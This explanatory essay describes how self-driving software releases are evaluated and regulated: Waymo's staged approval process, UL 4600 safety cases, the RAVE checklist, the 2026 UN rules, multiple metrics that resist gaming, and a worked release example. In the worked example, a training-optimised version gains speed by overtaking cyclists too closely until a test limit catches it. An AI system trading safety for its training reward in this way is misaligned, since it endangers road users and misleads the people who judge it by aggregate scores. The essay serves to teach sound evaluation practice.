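Before each evaluation, the specialists responsible for these methods propose targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them. The specialists then report on the new software, the committee makes a recommendation, and the board decides. Setting the targets first makes it harder to lower a standard after seeing a disappointing score.

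The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or cap the number of miles. If a version might have either 0.7 or 3 injury crashes per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles limits the expected number of crashes to 0.3 even at the higher rate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that monitoring after a release shows whether the cars are meeting the metrics used to approve it.

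Favarò and colleagues do not give the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. The paper appeared in May 2025, three months before the software release that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. Either the tests did not include a car that had already stopped for a bus, or their results did not prevent the release. Incidents need to be investigated because even a thorough process can miss a fault.

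### Safety cases, UL 4600 and RAVE

Waymo documents this process in a safety case, the kind of argument that California's 2026 rules also require. UL 4600, a standard first published by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, sets out what such an argument for an autonomous vehicle should cover. The developer has to state its claims, support them, and choose indicators that would reveal in service whether a claim was false. For example, a developer that claims its cars detect cyclists at 60 metres should keep measuring the detection distance on the road. The standard does not specify a crash rate or a test course.

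A safety case addresses whether one system is acceptable, not whether it is safer than another system or than human drivers. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) offers 15 recommendations for comparisons with human drivers. The checklist, whose name stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, came out of a meeting of researchers from universities, insurers and self-driving companies, including Waymo and Cruise. Waymo says the checklist is becoming an international standard.

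The recommendations include matching the two sets of crashes and miles, reporting uncertainty, and erring towards underestimating the car's safety when a bias remains. Researchers should also be cautious about using minor crashes to predict serious ones, because the causes may differ.

One recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The two contain the same information, but miles per crash can mislead. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 miles per crash prevents 5 crashes in every million miles. Going from 1 million to 2 million prevents only half a crash over the same distance, although the increase in miles per crash is ten times as large.

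In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a more general "evaluation contract" for any AI system in use. Before comparing systems, the evaluator states which ability is being compared, which outcome represents it, how many chances each system had to fail, where it operated, how the data were produced and what it is being compared with. Disengagement reports fail on several of these points. Lin and colleagues do not test whether the contract leads to better decisions.

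### The rules adopted in 2026

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted its rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, monitor their cars in service and record safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

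The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft sets no numerical thresholds and states its performance requirements in words, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

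Without a fixed test, a manufacturer cannot tune its software to pass one, which avoids one problem with proxies. But manufacturers choose much of the evidence, and regulators need enough expertise to challenge it. Two companies could also interpret "competent" differently. In May the UK proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The manufacturer could compare the car with a model of a careful driver or specify how such a driver behaves.

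The rules' effect will vary by country. A United Nations notice (2026) allows members of the relevant agreement to reject the regulation or decline to apply it from the start. China is preparing mandatory national standards based on the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The rules do not automatically become US law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations. The EU already had similar requirements, including criteria for judging virtual test results.

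### Can companies game all the measures at once?

Using several metrics helps only if they fail for different reasons. Manheim points out that testing students in more subjects does nothing about cheating if they can cheat in every exam. Suppose each of three tests misses 20 per cent of unsafe versions. If the misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of unsafe versions pass all three. If a flaw in a shared simulator makes all three tests miss the same versions, 20 per cent still pass. A developer should therefore draw measures from different sources, such as simulation, a test track, the road and outside complaints. Each new measure also needs its own check for loopholes.

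When a test is secret, a company that fails may not know why, and the public can't tell whether the examiner was fair. Manheim accepts that secrecy damages trust and adds that examiners may leak the test. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by publishing the goal, the pass mark and a list of 10,000 scenarios, then drawing 200 at random after the company has frozen its software. It could publish the draw afterwards. A version that fails in 2 per cent of the listed scenarios would have a 98 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 200. Companies could still tune their software to the whole list, so the list has to cover what happens on real roads and change over time.

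Metrics can't replace human judgement, which has its own biases. Ratings by colleagues can reward people who are good at pleasing others, and a committee that chooses its measures after seeing the results may justify what it already wanted. Its members also have a reason to see a failing score as minor when a launch date is approaching. Waymo tries to reduce such bias by keeping the people who write the safety case separate from the teams that run the evaluations, though the writers are still employees. The UN draft also provides for external audits.

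A company can also test its experts' judgement. Before the discussion, each committee member writes down a verdict and a forecast, such as the number of close calls in the first 200,000 miles. Comparing the forecasts with the results over several releases would show whose judgement deserves more weight.

### A worked example: should the company release version B?

Suppose a company's robotaxis drive a million miles a week on version A of its software and have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. Version B earned a higher reward in training and makes trips 4 per cent faster. The company's written goal is that passengers arrive and that people in or near the car are hurt no more often than with version A. The company sets the following plan before testing B.

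| Stage | Measure | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen software, 3,000 new scenarios | Simulated crashes, by type of road user | Exceeding the limit for any type |
| 3,000 simulated stopped school buses | Illegal passes | One or more |
| 100,000 miles with safety drivers | Mistakes that would have injured someone, found by replaying every takeover | One or more without a known cause and a tested fix |
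| 5 per cent of the fleet for four weeks | Close calls | 55 or more |
| Whole fleet for 20 weeks | Injury crashes | 22 or more |

The table omits the training reward because B has already optimised it. The 4 per cent time saving counts only if B passes every stage.

The limits for the new scenarios come from version A's results, with an allowance for chance of twice the square root of A's count.

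| Other road user | Scenarios | Crashes with A | Limit for B | Crashes with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2,400 | 96 | 115 | 48 |
| Pedestrian | 400 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 200 | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 3,000 | 118 | None | 84 |

B crashes in 29 per cent fewer scenarios overall, so a company that looked only at the total would approve it, but the limit for cyclists stops the release. The engineers discover that B saves time partly by overtaking cyclists more closely, and correct this. Because they have now studied the failed scenarios, they must test the revised version on new ones.

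Suppose it passes them, as well as the bus test and the miles with safety drivers, and goes to 5 per cent of the fleet. Those cars drive 200,000 miles in four weeks. At version A's rate, the expected number of injury crashes would be only 0.14, too low to decide whether it passes this stage.

Close calls are more common than injuries. Version A has 200 per million miles, so the company expects 40 in 200,000 miles if Version B has the same rate. If B is no worse than A, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of reaching the limit of 55, but if it has twice as many close calls, the chance is over 99 per cent. Using close calls this way works only if they rose and fell with injuries in earlier versions, which the company has to check before it sets the limit.

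Over the next 20 weeks the whole fleet drives 20 million miles, a distance in which version A would have 14 injury crashes. A version that is no worse would reach the limit of 22 about 3 per cent of the time, and one that is twice as dangerous would reach it about 90 per cent of the time. But by then the more dangerous version would have caused about 14 extra injury crashes, so the company can't wait for the crash count before acting.

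The plan therefore has one more rule that applies at every stage on the road. If a car endangers someone by breaking a traffic law, a safety manager whose pay does not depend on the launch date returns the fleet to version A. Investigators search the logs for similar events, and B goes back on the road only after they find the cause and B passes new tests built around it.
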